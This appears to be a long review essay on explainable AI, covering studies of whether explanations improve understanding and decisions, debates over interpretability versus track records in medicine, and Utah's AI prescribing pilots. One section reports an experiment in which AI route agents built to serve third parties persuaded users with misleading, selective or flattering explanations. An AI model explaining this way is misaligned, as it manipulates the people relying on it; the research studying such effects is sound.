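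Zhu and colleagues allow for purposes other than catching the AI's mistakes. People may want to understand a system to decide what to pursue, act effectively, take part in collective decisions, or satisfy their curiosity. OpenAI's release of a collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 partly prompted the proposal. A computer can check a proof that no mathematician has understood, so the researchers want separate records of whether a result is acceptable and whether anyone understands it. They have tried the approach only on two hypothetical cases, which show how a team could write such requirements but not whether people would understand more as a result.

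A critic might object that standards of understanding tied to a person and a purpose are too easy to meet. A lender could decide that applicants need to know only that its decision is final, and then claim that every applicant understands the decision.

Zhu and colleagues reply that what counts as adequate understanding depends on the recipient, the subject and the purpose, but the truth does not depend on the recipient's preferences. Similarly, a pilot may need better vision than a driver, but neither can pass an eyesight test by feeling that they see well. If an applicant's purpose is to get a loan within five years, it is a matter of fact whether they can tell which changes would be enough.

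This answers the worry that understanding would become a matter of opinion, but the lender can still use its trick because it chose the purpose. Writing the requirement down makes the low standard visible but doesn't raise it. The people who depend on an explanation, or someone acting for them, therefore need a say in what it has to enable them to do. Zhu and colleagues say each requirement must name who can revise it, and they want the assessor to agree on the criteria before the test. But they accept that understanding alone cannot settle who should have the authority to decide.

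### Feeling that one understands

People's answers are unreliable when they are asked whether they understand something, although asking is the easiest way to find out. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the best-known evidence, a 2002 experiment by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

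People rated their understanding of mechanisms higher before trying to explain them than afterwards. Psychologists call this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. This difference suggests that the ratings did not fall simply because people become more modest when they rate themselves a second time.

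*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people mistake functional understanding for mechanistic understanding, so they may partly be answering an easier question than the one the researchers asked. For example, a loan officer who has used a model for a year may truthfully say they know how it works, but mean only that they can use the software.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that the illusion will grow as AI makes answers easier to obtain, because people may believe they know whatever they can easily look up. This is not an experimental result, but it is another reason not to rely on self-reports. Speith and colleagues exclude self-reports altogether as a measure of understanding.

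Self-reports can still be useful for narrower purposes. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) used a sample of 1,440 participants to develop two short questionnaires that measure how well people think they understand a model's inputs. If a lender says it refused a loan because of low "income" and "character", most people will know what income means but may wonder about character. A low rating for "character" would show that the lender should choose a clearer input or define the word. A high rating would not show that anyone could work out what the model does with that input, and Rossberg and colleagues say that they measure perceived understanding.

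Rozenblit and Keil's procedure also suggests an easy way to improve XAI studies that ask for ratings. Participants could explain the model's behaviour in writing before rating their understanding. Their ratings would probably be lower, and researchers could check the written explanations.

### Predicting the model

A more demanding approach is to ask people what a model will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested whether saliency maps helped 64 participants with technical backgrounds predict an image classifier's output. For each of 14 new images, participants saw 12 similar images with the classifier's labels. They then predicted whether it would recognise a cat or, in other cases, a horse in the new image. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for the 12 examples. Half of those with maps and half of those without saw the classifier's numerical scores.

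Participants with saliency maps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in a test of 14 images. The scores had no significant effect. Neither the maps nor the scores changed how confident people were in their predictions.

Even 60.7% is lower than the score participants would have achieved by always predicting "yes". The classifier correctly recognised the animal in six of the 14 images, missed it in four, and detected an animal that was not there in the other four. Its output was therefore "yes" for ten images, so always predicting "yes" would have been right 71% of the time. Participants did not know these proportions and could not be expected to choose this strategy, but the comparison shows that even with the maps they were far from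 knowing how the classifier behaved.

Participants had the most trouble predicting the classifier's mistakes. Across all groups, they correctly predicted its output for 79.4% of the images it got right, but for only 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of the animals it missed. They expected it to be right about two-thirds of the time, but it was right on fewer than half of the images they saw. A doctor or loan officer who made the same error would trust a model in cases where they should question it.

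The maps did change what people paid attention to. Participants who saw them were more likely to mention things a map can highlight, such as a horse's legs or outline, and less likely to mention the background or the colours. This may have helped with some images. But a map cannot highlight a general property such as poor contrast, so it could also distract people from the reason for a mistake.

The study tested one older network and one way of making saliency maps, so its percentages are weak evidence about current systems. It does show that a method can make people notice relevant features without giving them much ability to predict what the model will do. This shortcoming of the method does not undermine understanding as a goal. If anything, the result supports Páez's demand that researchers test whether explanations produce understanding instead of assuming they do.

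*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) raises a harder problem, because its participants did learn to predict a model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. For each version, some participants saw how much every feature added to the price, and others saw only the final estimate. The two models gave the same rounded prices for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

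In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw inside the two-feature model were the best at predicting its estimates. They were also slightly more confident in the model than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. But they followed its estimates no more closely on ordinary apartments, and their own price estimates were no better, even though most people would have done better by accepting the model's.

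The results for unusual apartments were worse. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, and therefore greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this figure stayed closer to the model's excessive price than people who could not see inside the model, although seeing the figure might have been expected to help them notice the problem. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

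Later experiments suggested that people overlooked the unusual apartments because they had too much information. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those with a transparent model then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the disadvantage of transparency.

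People who saw how the model worked had information that could have exposed the mistake, but they needed a reason to look for one, so the result doesn't show that this knowledge made them worse at judging the model. In Speith and colleagues' terms, seeing the model's workings improved predicting but not assessing. A researcher who tested only prediction would have recommended the transparent version and missed its main drawback.

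### Making better decisions

By 2020, several studies had reported that explanations helped people make better decisions with AI. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all of these studies the AI alone would have done better than people using its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone identified 51.1% correctly, people with AI help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87%. Explanations could raise people's scores in such a study simply by persuading them to agree with the AI more often.

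To remove this shortcut, Bansal and colleagues chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. A team could then do better than either partner only if people accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The researchers paid a bonus for accuracy, and on the reviews participants could not earn the largest bonuses by copying the AI.

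The teams did better than people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People reached 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when they also saw the words that most influenced its recommendation.

This average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's choice tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose the AI is right about 42 of 50 reviews. If an explanation raises people's accuracy on those 42 by 2 percentage points and lowers it on the other eight by 10 points, they gain about 0.8 of a correct answer and lose about as much. Their overall accuracy hardly changes, but the people affected by the AI's eight mistakes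 would be worse off.

The book reviews were an exception, since explaining the AI's choice improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of its mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less. This fits the apartment experiments, in which people corrected the model more successfully once they had a reason to notice something was wrong.

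For the reviews, one of the researchers selected convincing phrases by hand, but these explanations did not work significantly better than the ones the AI system generated. The team also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was uncertain. This made people less likely to follow uncertain advice, which helps only if they can then find the right answer, and their final decisions were not significantly more accurate.

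Participants nevertheless liked some of the explanations. On the law school questions, 63% of those who received adaptive explanations written by experts found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence. A company that judged the explanations by customer satisfaction would have considered them a success, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

Bansal and colleagues warn that testing whether people can guess a model's output may be a misleading way to judge how well they will work with it. This is a good reason to measure decisions directly. But the experiment did not test whether explanations had helped anyone understand the AI, so it cannot show that understanding does not improve decisions. The participants saw explanations of single recommendations, which may have taught them little about when the AI was likely to be wrong.

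### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can influence people even when they learn nothing from it. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) showed 50 participants maps with several routes and the time each would take. After participants chose a route, an AI agent recommended another, typically longer one, and they could change their minds. The researchers had designed the agents to serve someone else's interests, such as those of a shop owner who wanted more cars to pass the shop.

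One agent gave a long, truthful but unhelpful account of things such as topography and traffic signals. Another compared its preferred route only with slower ones. These two agents changed people's choices more than 43% of the time. An agent that recited general formulas for speed and distance changed them 15% of the time, and one that flattered participants about their taste did so 18% of the time.

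Of the 50 participants, 44 (88%) changed their minds at least once. That figure depends on how many opportunities people had to do so. Even someone who changed their mind only 15% of the time would have an 86% chance of doing so at least once in 12 opportunities. The rates for each agent are therefore more informative.

For comparison, Masters and colleagues built an agent that also made bad recommendations but gave no explicit explanation and listed the routes in a table by speed. It changed people's choices 10.7% of the time. The comparison suggests that much of the other agent's influence came from its explanations, but the table also made the fastest route easier to see, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

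At the end, participants could choose an agent to install in their own car. The most popular choice, at 40%, was the one that had given the long, truthful but useless account. This poses a difficulty for the view that a good explanation only has to be true and satisfying. A simple test of ability, such as asking participants what they had learned about the route, would have exposed the problem.

Language models make fluent explanations easy to produce. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue that these models could help professionals who have little use for a list of SHAP values. A nurse who learns that a patient's age contributed +0.12 to a recommended dose may still not know why the dose makes medical sense. A language model could relate the recommendation to the patient's condition and the usual care, adapt its wording to the nurse's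 knowledge, and answer further questions. The proposal draws on interviews with six nursing staff and six AI experts. These interviews show what some users want, but they did not test whether such explanations help anyone understand.

The main risk is that a model can also justify a bad recommendation. Bansal and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of the possible effect. The AI methods available to them could not write reasonable explanations for the law school questions, so a researcher wrote a short supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones. When the AI chose a wrong answer, the argument for it tended to make people less accurate. Language models can now write such arguments on request. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that explanations must remain faithful and medically sound, but a nurse cannot judge this from how well an explanation reads.

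Interactive help from AI may still improve people's abilities if its designers aim for that. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which people performed worse on their own after unrestricted help from AI, and another by Kestin and colleagues in which a structured AI tutor helped people learn. These studies concern how well people learn a subject, not how well they understand an AI system's decisions. But they suggest that XAI researchers should test people again without the explanation, since someone may answer correctly only while the answer is on the screen.

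### Understanding more and deciding no better

The apartment experiments are the clearest case of people getting better at predicting a model without making better decisions. The reverse can happen too. Zhu and colleagues report that when Buçinca and colleagues designed AI assistance to improve both decisions and learning, learning improved less consistently than decisions did.

Whether this counts against understanding as a goal depends partly on how one defines understanding. Páez measures it by a person's success in using a system. If success means making good decisions, then the participants who saw the transparent model did not understand it any better, and nobody can understand a system better without making better decisions. This definition avoids the problem, but makes it unclear why XAI should talk about understanding at all, since researchers could simply measure decisions.

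The philosopher Maya Krishnan similarly argues that researchers should pursue aims such as fairness directly, without first trying to define terms like "explainability" and "understanding". Speith and colleagues reply that the same abilities are useful for many aims, so they are worth studying in their own right. They add that people sometimes need to understand a system to find out whether it has achieved an aim. A hiring system might treat everyone fairly, but April could not know this unless she could assess its decisions.

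If understanding includes abilities such as predicting, it can improve while decisions stay the same. Defenders of understanding as a goal can then say that participants in the apartment experiments had the wrong ability for the task, since they needed to assess the model's prices. This is plausible, but defenders could say the same after any disappointing result. To make the claim testable, researchers have to name the ability in advance and then check whether people who have more of it make better decisions, which an understanding requirement would commit them to doing.

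Explanations also have uses other than supporting decisions of this kind. The participants in these experiments predicted a classifier's outputs, priced apartments, judged texts or chose routes. None was in the position of the refused applicant, who does not decide whether to grant the loan and wants to know what to do next. A suitable experiment would give some refused applicants an explanation and others only the refusal, then ask both groups which of several plans would get them the loan.

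## Relying on a model without understanding it

People rely on many things they do not understand, such as lifts and painkillers, because those things have worked well in the past. Some philosophers think people can rely on AI models for the same reason. They would say that XAI was wrong to aim at explanation and that Páez is wrong to aim at understanding instead. They think a model has to be safe, fair and accurate, and that people can often check this directly.

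### Interpretability as a means

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) makes the most general case for this view. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People mostly want interpretability for the sake of further goals, such as safety, non-discrimination and justified belief in what a model says.
2. They can often reach these goals without interpreting the model.
3. "Interpretability" and related words have no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a given technical feature provides it.
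4. So, where possible, people should discuss the further goals and consider every way of reaching them.

Krishnan thinks that people who talk of a "black box problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem. Suppose a regulator worries that a lender's model treats women unfairly. A regulator that sees this as a problem of opacity will try to find out how the model works, but one that sees it as discrimination can also compare the approval rates of similar men and women, or make the lender correct its training data.

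Statistical methods may help in harder cases too. One definition of fairness requires a model to make errors at the same rates for each group, while another requires its positive predictions to be right equally often for each group. Grote and Buchholz cite an argument by Beigang that methods from causal inference, which can be tried without interpreting the model, can modify the two definitions so that they are always compatible. The accepted view had been that no model could satisfy both definitions at once.

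Krishnan also distinguishes what caused a decision from what would justify it. Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021) summarizes the paper and quotes a comparison with someone who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. The description may be true, but it gives no reason to accept the answer. Likewise, a doctor who could follow every signal in a network might still not know whether its diagnosis was right.

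Step 2 is true of problems that someone has already thought of. The regulator can test for sex discrimination because it suspects sex discrimination. But LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which nobody would have thought to test for. Explanations are therefore useful for finding problems as well as solving them.

Step 3 is a good objection to vague demands for interpretability, but it has less force against understanding defined as a list of abilities that researchers can test. The regulator's own tests provide some understanding in this sense, since the regulator can now say what would have happened to an applicant of the other sex. For some people, being able to answer such questions is most of the goal. The refused applicant wants to know what would get them a loan, and they would not learn this from proof that the lender's model is fair and accurate.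 Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar argument about medicine. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes him pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century, and why it works is still uncertain. It would have been wrong to withhold these drugs until someone found out how they worked.

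London wants hospitals to judge AI models as they judge drugs, preferably by randomised controlled trials. Such a trial assigns the treatment at random, so the patients who get it and those who don't are alike on average in age, severity of illness and every other factor, known or unknown. A large difference in their health afterwards is therefore probably due to the treatment. According to Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), London also thinks causal explanations of a model's output are often misleading, because models learn associations and medical knowledge is incomplete.

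Preferring a model because people can follow it may therefore lead to more deaths. If an opaque model misses 3% of cancers and a simpler one misses 5%, the simpler model would miss 200 more among 10,000 patients with cancer. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" without concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the risk. Some patients seem to agree. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries in which people were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

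The comparison is a strong argument against requiring everyone to know a model's mechanism, but a weaker one against requiring understanding. Doctors who prescribed aspirin without knowing its mechanism still knew what it was for, roughly what a larger dose would do and which patients should avoid it. On an ability account, they had a functional understanding of the drug, which guided how they used it. A doctor who knows only that a model is right 95% of the time knows much less about the model than those doctors knew about aspirin.

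In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) object that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, because users need to know enough about them to control the ways they can fail. Cinà and colleagues add that ignorance of how a drug works is a gap researchers should try to fill, not a standard for other technologies. They also think explanations can make trials more efficient, since developers can reject a clinically implausible model before anyone spends years testing it on patients.

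### What counts as evidence of reliability

In epistemology, *reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A person who sees a cup on the table is justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about optics. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations, whose calculations are often too long for anyone to check, and called the result *computational reliabilism*. Durán and Karin Jongsma later extended it to medical AI. As Grote reports, they rely on four kinds of evidence:

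1. **Verification and validation.** Developers check that the program carries out the intended calculation and that its results match real data.
2. **Robustness analysis.** They check that the results hold up when conditions or assumptions change somewhat.
3. **A history of implementations.** They look at where such systems have succeeded and failed before.
4. **Expert knowledge.** Specialists judge whether the methods and results make sense.

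People can collect all this evidence without tracing a single decision through the model, but the record can have gaps that are easy to miss. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 570 of them repay, so it appears to be right 95% of the time. It never learns whether the other 400 would have repaid. If 300 of them would have, the lender made the right decision about only 670 of the 1,000 applicants, or 67%. It could discover this by lending to some people its model would refuse.

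Grote's main objection is that the four conditions are too vague, because they do not specify how accurate or robust a medical model has to be. Under Durán and Jongsma's formal definition, a reliable model is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. If a hospital's old model was right 55% of the time, a new one that was right 57% of the time might then count as reliable. Supporters could fill this gap by setting thresholds for each use.

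The fourth condition also requires some understanding, because an expert who judges whether a model's results make sense has to understand the disease, and probably something about what the model responds to. Durán and Jongsma accept that transparency could be a further safeguard, but do not think it is enough to justify trust. The practical difference between them and Páez is therefore smaller than it first appears. For Durán and Jongsma, a few experts can establish that a model is reliable, and everyone else can depend on the result.

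### When a record stops applying

Páez's main reply to reliabilists is that future data may not resemble the data on which a model was shown to be reliable. Grote argues that this makes models unlike drugs. If a drug trial included all the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect similar effects elsewhere. But a model can fail at another hospital in the same city because the staff label data differently or use another camera. A model for detecting diabetic eye disease surpassed expert ophthalmologists during training, but in Thailand it could not grade many of the images from one hospital because the lighting was poor.

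An average can hide this kind of weakness. Suppose a model classifies 95% of well-lit images correctly but only 60% of dark ones. Its overall accuracy would be 91.5% at a hospital where 10% of images are dark, but 77.5% at a clinic where half of them are.

It is less clear that understanding the model would prevent such failures. The hospital's staff needed to know that the model required well-lit images, which they could have learned from a trial run in their own clinic. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well in new places. Developers could instead, for example, train it on larger and more varied data. But privacy rules make medical data hard to collect, and the data usually contain too many misleading cues to remove them all. If developers know which cues a model uses, they at least know what to test.

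It is also hard to tell from a model's track record which individual decisions are wrong. If 2% of patients have a rare condition and a model misdiagnoses every one of them, it can still be right 98% of the time. Grote therefore thinks opacity matters in medicine when it stops people from judging whether a model will work elsewhere, or stops doctors from knowing when to overrule it. Relying on a model can also harm training, because junior doctors tend to defer to it and may not become experts themselves.

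On this pragmatic account, nobody has to remove a model's opacity unless it gets in the way of some purpose. Even then, Grote does not assume that explanations would solve the problem, and in 2023 knew of no study that had tested whether XAI methods helped medical professionals in realistic clinical settings.

### Accuracy and patients' health

Hatherley and colleagues argue, against London, that a blanket preference for accuracy can also be a lethal prejudice, because an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it. People sometimes reject a model's advice even after seeing it do well, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. It is more common among experts and people who have seen the model make a mistake, and when the model seems opaque.

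A less accurate model could lead to more correct decisions if doctors follow it more often. Suppose, as an invented example, that doctors are right 80% of the time without help, and are equally likely to follow a model whether it is right or wrong. If an opaque model is right 95% of the time and they follow it in 60% of cases, using their own judgement in the rest, their final decisions are right 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89% of the time. If an interpretable model is right 92% of the time and they follow it in 90% of cases, their decisions are right 90.8% of the time, which is 18 more correct decisions per 1,000 patients.

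Whether this happens in practice depends on how people respond to the interpretable model. The apartment experiments are not encouraging, because seeing how the model worked made people follow it more closely only when it was badly wrong. Doctors might also come to accept an opaque model once it had a long track record.

London could also accept much of the argument. A trial that measures patients' health would include the effects of doctors ignoring the model. Hatherley and colleagues show that a high score on test images is not enough, but London already wanted stronger evidence. If an interpretable model led to better health in a fair trial, London would have no reason to prefer the opaque one.

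They also argue that accuracy is not always what doctors want from a model, a point that trials do not address. In one study, some pathologists only wanted the system to draw their attention to suspicious areas of an image, which they would then examine themselves. One said it "doesn't have to be very accurate". For this purpose, seeing why the system marked an area may matter more to a pathologist than the system's accuracy.

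### Using simple models instead

Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should use an opaque model for high-stakes decisions unless someone has shown that no interpretable model is as accurate. An interpretable model is constrained so that people can follow it. For example, it may use only a few inputs, add up their separate effects, or never lower a score because income is higher.

The lender's score shows that a simple model can sometimes match a complicated one if the difficult step is done while preparing the data. No weighted sum of income and history equals their product for every applicant. But if the lender first takes the logarithm of each input, adding the logarithms gives the same decisions as multiplying the inputs, for everyone with some income and some history. The refused applicant gets log 2 + log 3 ≈ 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78, which is below the new pass mark of log 10 = 1.

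Rudin thinks this kind of preparation often closes the gap when the inputs are already meaningful, such as income or blood pressure. People who can see what a model is doing can also find mistakes in the data and improve the next version. Cinà and colleagues cite a simple model for predicting strokes that matched the accuracy of the best machine-learning methods and was as easy to follow as the scoring systems doctors already used. *how transparency changed over time* gives the example of a 2018 contest to predict credit risk, a problem that a simple algorithm could solve as well as a complicated one.

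Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means almost nothing, so designers have constrained neural networks instead of replacing them. One such network, BagNet, classifies a picture by adding up the evidence from small patches, so anyone can see exactly how much each patch contributed. It came close to the best networks of its time on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

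Alina Barnett, Rudin and colleagues built a network that compares a lesion in a mammogram with typical examples it has learned. It scored about 0.84 at distinguishing malignant from benign lesions, compared with 0.91 for radiologists. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant lesion gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen benign one. As Grote notes, it is unclear how an unconstrained network would have done on the same images, so the study does not show whether being interpretable made this one less accurate.

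In 2025, Cinà and colleagues concluded that simple models are sometimes, but not always, less accurate, and that people should decide case by case whether the loss of accuracy is worth it. This seems right for tables of medical or financial data. For other tasks, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or deciding what to ask a patient next, no simple model performs nearly as well as a complex one. Grote likewise doubts that a regression model or decision tree could replace a deep network that does exceptionally well at a clinical task.

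Even when a simple model is available, people may be able to follow each of its decisions without understanding the model as a whole. A decision tree with ten yes-or-no questions for each applicant can have 1,024 endpoints. An applicant can easily follow the ten questions that led to their own refusal, but hardly anyone could say in general which applicants would be refused.

A person may also know a rule completely without knowing why it works. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with fewer than two bank accounts, because such people have often failed to repay. This rule is about as simple as a model can be, but a loan officer who does not know why the number of accounts predicts repayment cannot tell whether it will still do so once applicants hear about the rule and open a second account. Simple models make understanding easier to acquire, but researchers still have to test whether people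 have acquired it.

### A diagnostic system that outscores doctors

Reliabilists now have stronger examples than London had in 2019. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step, and Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

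*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) described an earlier version of the system. A language model plays five doctors who debate what to do next. One keeps a ranked list of likely diagnoses, for example, and another looks for evidence against the leading one. The system starts with a few sentences about the patient and must request any further information. A second language model, which has the full case file, answers its questions and supplies test results. A third grades the final diagnosis, and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

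The gap between 83% and 36% is large enough that it should affect how willing a doctor is to overrule the system. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 of its diagnoses, of which 83 are right. If the doctor corrects four of the 17 mistakes but replaces ten right answers with wrong ones, only 77 will be right. Understanding the system would help only if it let the doctor correct more answers than they made wrong.

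Doctors can also check many diagnoses without understanding the system. If it suggests a particular infection, they can order a test for it. This supports Krishnan's claim that people can justify a belief without interpreting the model that suggested it. But this kind of check does not work for every decision. When a model predicts that a patient's kidneys will fail within two days, waiting to see whether it is right defeats the purpose of the prediction.

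The system's record has limits that matter for hospital use. The cases were simulations, and for tests the original doctors had not ordered, the language model with the case file invented plausible results. Nori and colleagues had physicians review 508 of its responses, and the physicians found none that gave away the diagnosis. Still, invented results may be tidier than real ones. Microsoft compared the system with generalists working alone, although specialists or teams would usually handle such hard cases, and did not measure whether patients' health would improve.

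The record also applies only to the versions of the system that were tested. *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that much of the improvement came from the underlying language models and that the best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Aspirin stays the same drug for decades, but a hospital that installs a newer language model is using a system with a different record. The newer version may well be better, but someone has to check whether it is.

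In another study, published in *Science* in April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center tested an OpenAI model partly on real cases, from patients whom the hospital's emergency department had already treated. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey pointed out that the emergency task was to give a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage patients. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel talk to MAI-DxO and to compare its assessments with physicians'. This will test its accuracy on people instead of case files, though more accurate assessments do not guarantee that patients'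 health will improve.

### Prescribing on the strength of a record

An AI system in Utah is already building a track record with real patients. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which its AI prescribes acne treatments to new patients, choosing from a short list of skin products. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

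Groups of this size can miss rare mistakes. If a physician found no errors among the first 100 patients, that would be good evidence that the error rate was below about 3%, because a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 100 patients. After 500 patients without an error, the physician could conclude with the same confidence that the rate was below about 0.6%. A mistake that affects one patient in 2,000 would have only about a 22% chance of appearing among the first 500. These figures hold only if the physician would notice any mistake and later patients resemble the earlier ones.

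Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, shows how a system's record can change once it is in use. Before the pilot's results came in, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that the system's recommendations had matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases in the company's own data. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with a renewal in about 6.5% of all cases.

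The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, the sample was small, and physicians who disagree with the system are not always right. But the physicians worked for Doctronic, so there is little reason to think they judged it too harshly, and the state has begun an independent review. Without human review during the pilot, patients would have received those renewals based on the earlier figure.

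Acne treatment is a sensible place to try relying on an AI's record, because the wrong cream usually does less harm than the wrong heart medicine, and physicians can judge a prescription from what they know about skin without knowing how the AI chose it. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* identifies harder cases in the renewal programme, such as drugs whose doses need frequent adjustment and patients whose condition can change quickly. In these cases, even a recent record may be a poor guide to the current decision.

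The state also protects patients with the kinds of measures Krishnan has in mind, which do not depend on anyone understanding the model. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the pilot lasts 12 months, and Nolla's terms of service may not disclaim liability for harm that its AI causes. The agreement also provides for outside auditors, whom the state vets, and states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

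Understanding becomes more useful when something goes wrong. Suppose a physician checking the weekly sample finds that the AI has prescribed an acne cream for a rash that is not acne. The record now includes one more error, but the physician can't tell from it whether the mistake was isolated or the AI will repeat it for everyone with that rash. To find out, someone has to give the AI similar cases, change one detail at a time and work out what it is responding to.

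## What people are owed when a model decides about them

A model's good track record gives a lender a reason to use it, but a refused applicant learns nothing from it about their own case. The applicant might want to know what caused the refusal, what justifies it, how to get approved next time, or how to contest the decision. People often call all of these explanations, but a lender can provide any one without the others.

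The refused applicant, with an income of 20,000 and three years of credit history, scored 6 when the pass mark was 10. The lender could state the *cause* as SHAP shares of −8 for income and −6 for history, which don't show how to reach 10 or why a lender should decide this way. It could *justify* the refusal by showing that people who score below 10 default three times as often as others, without revealing what goes into the score. It could *advise* the applicant to apply again in two years but not mention credit history. Or it could let the applicant *contest* the refusal before a human reviewer but not give the applicant any reasons for it.

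The true cause of a decision can be a bad justification for it. If a lender admits that it refused a woman a loan because of her sex, she knows why it refused her and that the reason was bad.

In practice, the four support each other. Suppose the lender's records are wrong and the applicant has five years of history. The reviewer would reverse the refusal, but an applicant who doesn't know their history counted has no reason to check what the lender recorded.

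### The case for a right to explanation

In 2009, Washington, D.C. introduced a model called IMPACT to identify poorly performing teachers, and used its results to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the decisions. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people in this position have a moral right to an explanation, whether a model or an ordinary bureaucracy made the decision.

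The argument uses T. M. Scanlon's account of rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. To establish a right, one has to show three things:

1. The limit protects a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat.
2. It protects that interest better than the alternatives would.
3. Its cost is tolerable, in the sense that nobody could reasonably reject it.

The interest in this case is *informed self-advocacy*, which is people's ability to influence the rules they live under, plan to meet them, and get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Vredenburgh thinks this interest is weighty when an institution has authority over people who cannot realistically avoid it. For example, someone who needs credit to study or buy a home has to deal with lenders and their scores.

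To influence a rule or challenge its use, people need a normative explanation, which states the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan, they need a causal explanation, by which Vredenburgh means one that gives the causes of the outcome the rules are meant to secure, such as repaying a loan. Most XAI methods instead try to give the causes of the model's decision.

The difference is clear in the case of the lender that refuses everyone with fewer than two bank accounts. An applicant given a counterfactual explanation would learn to open a second account, which would not make them more likely to repay. Vredenburgh would have the lender explain what helps people repay, which discourages them from gaming the rule. But an applicant who followed this advice and kept a single account would still be refused, so people also need to know the rule.

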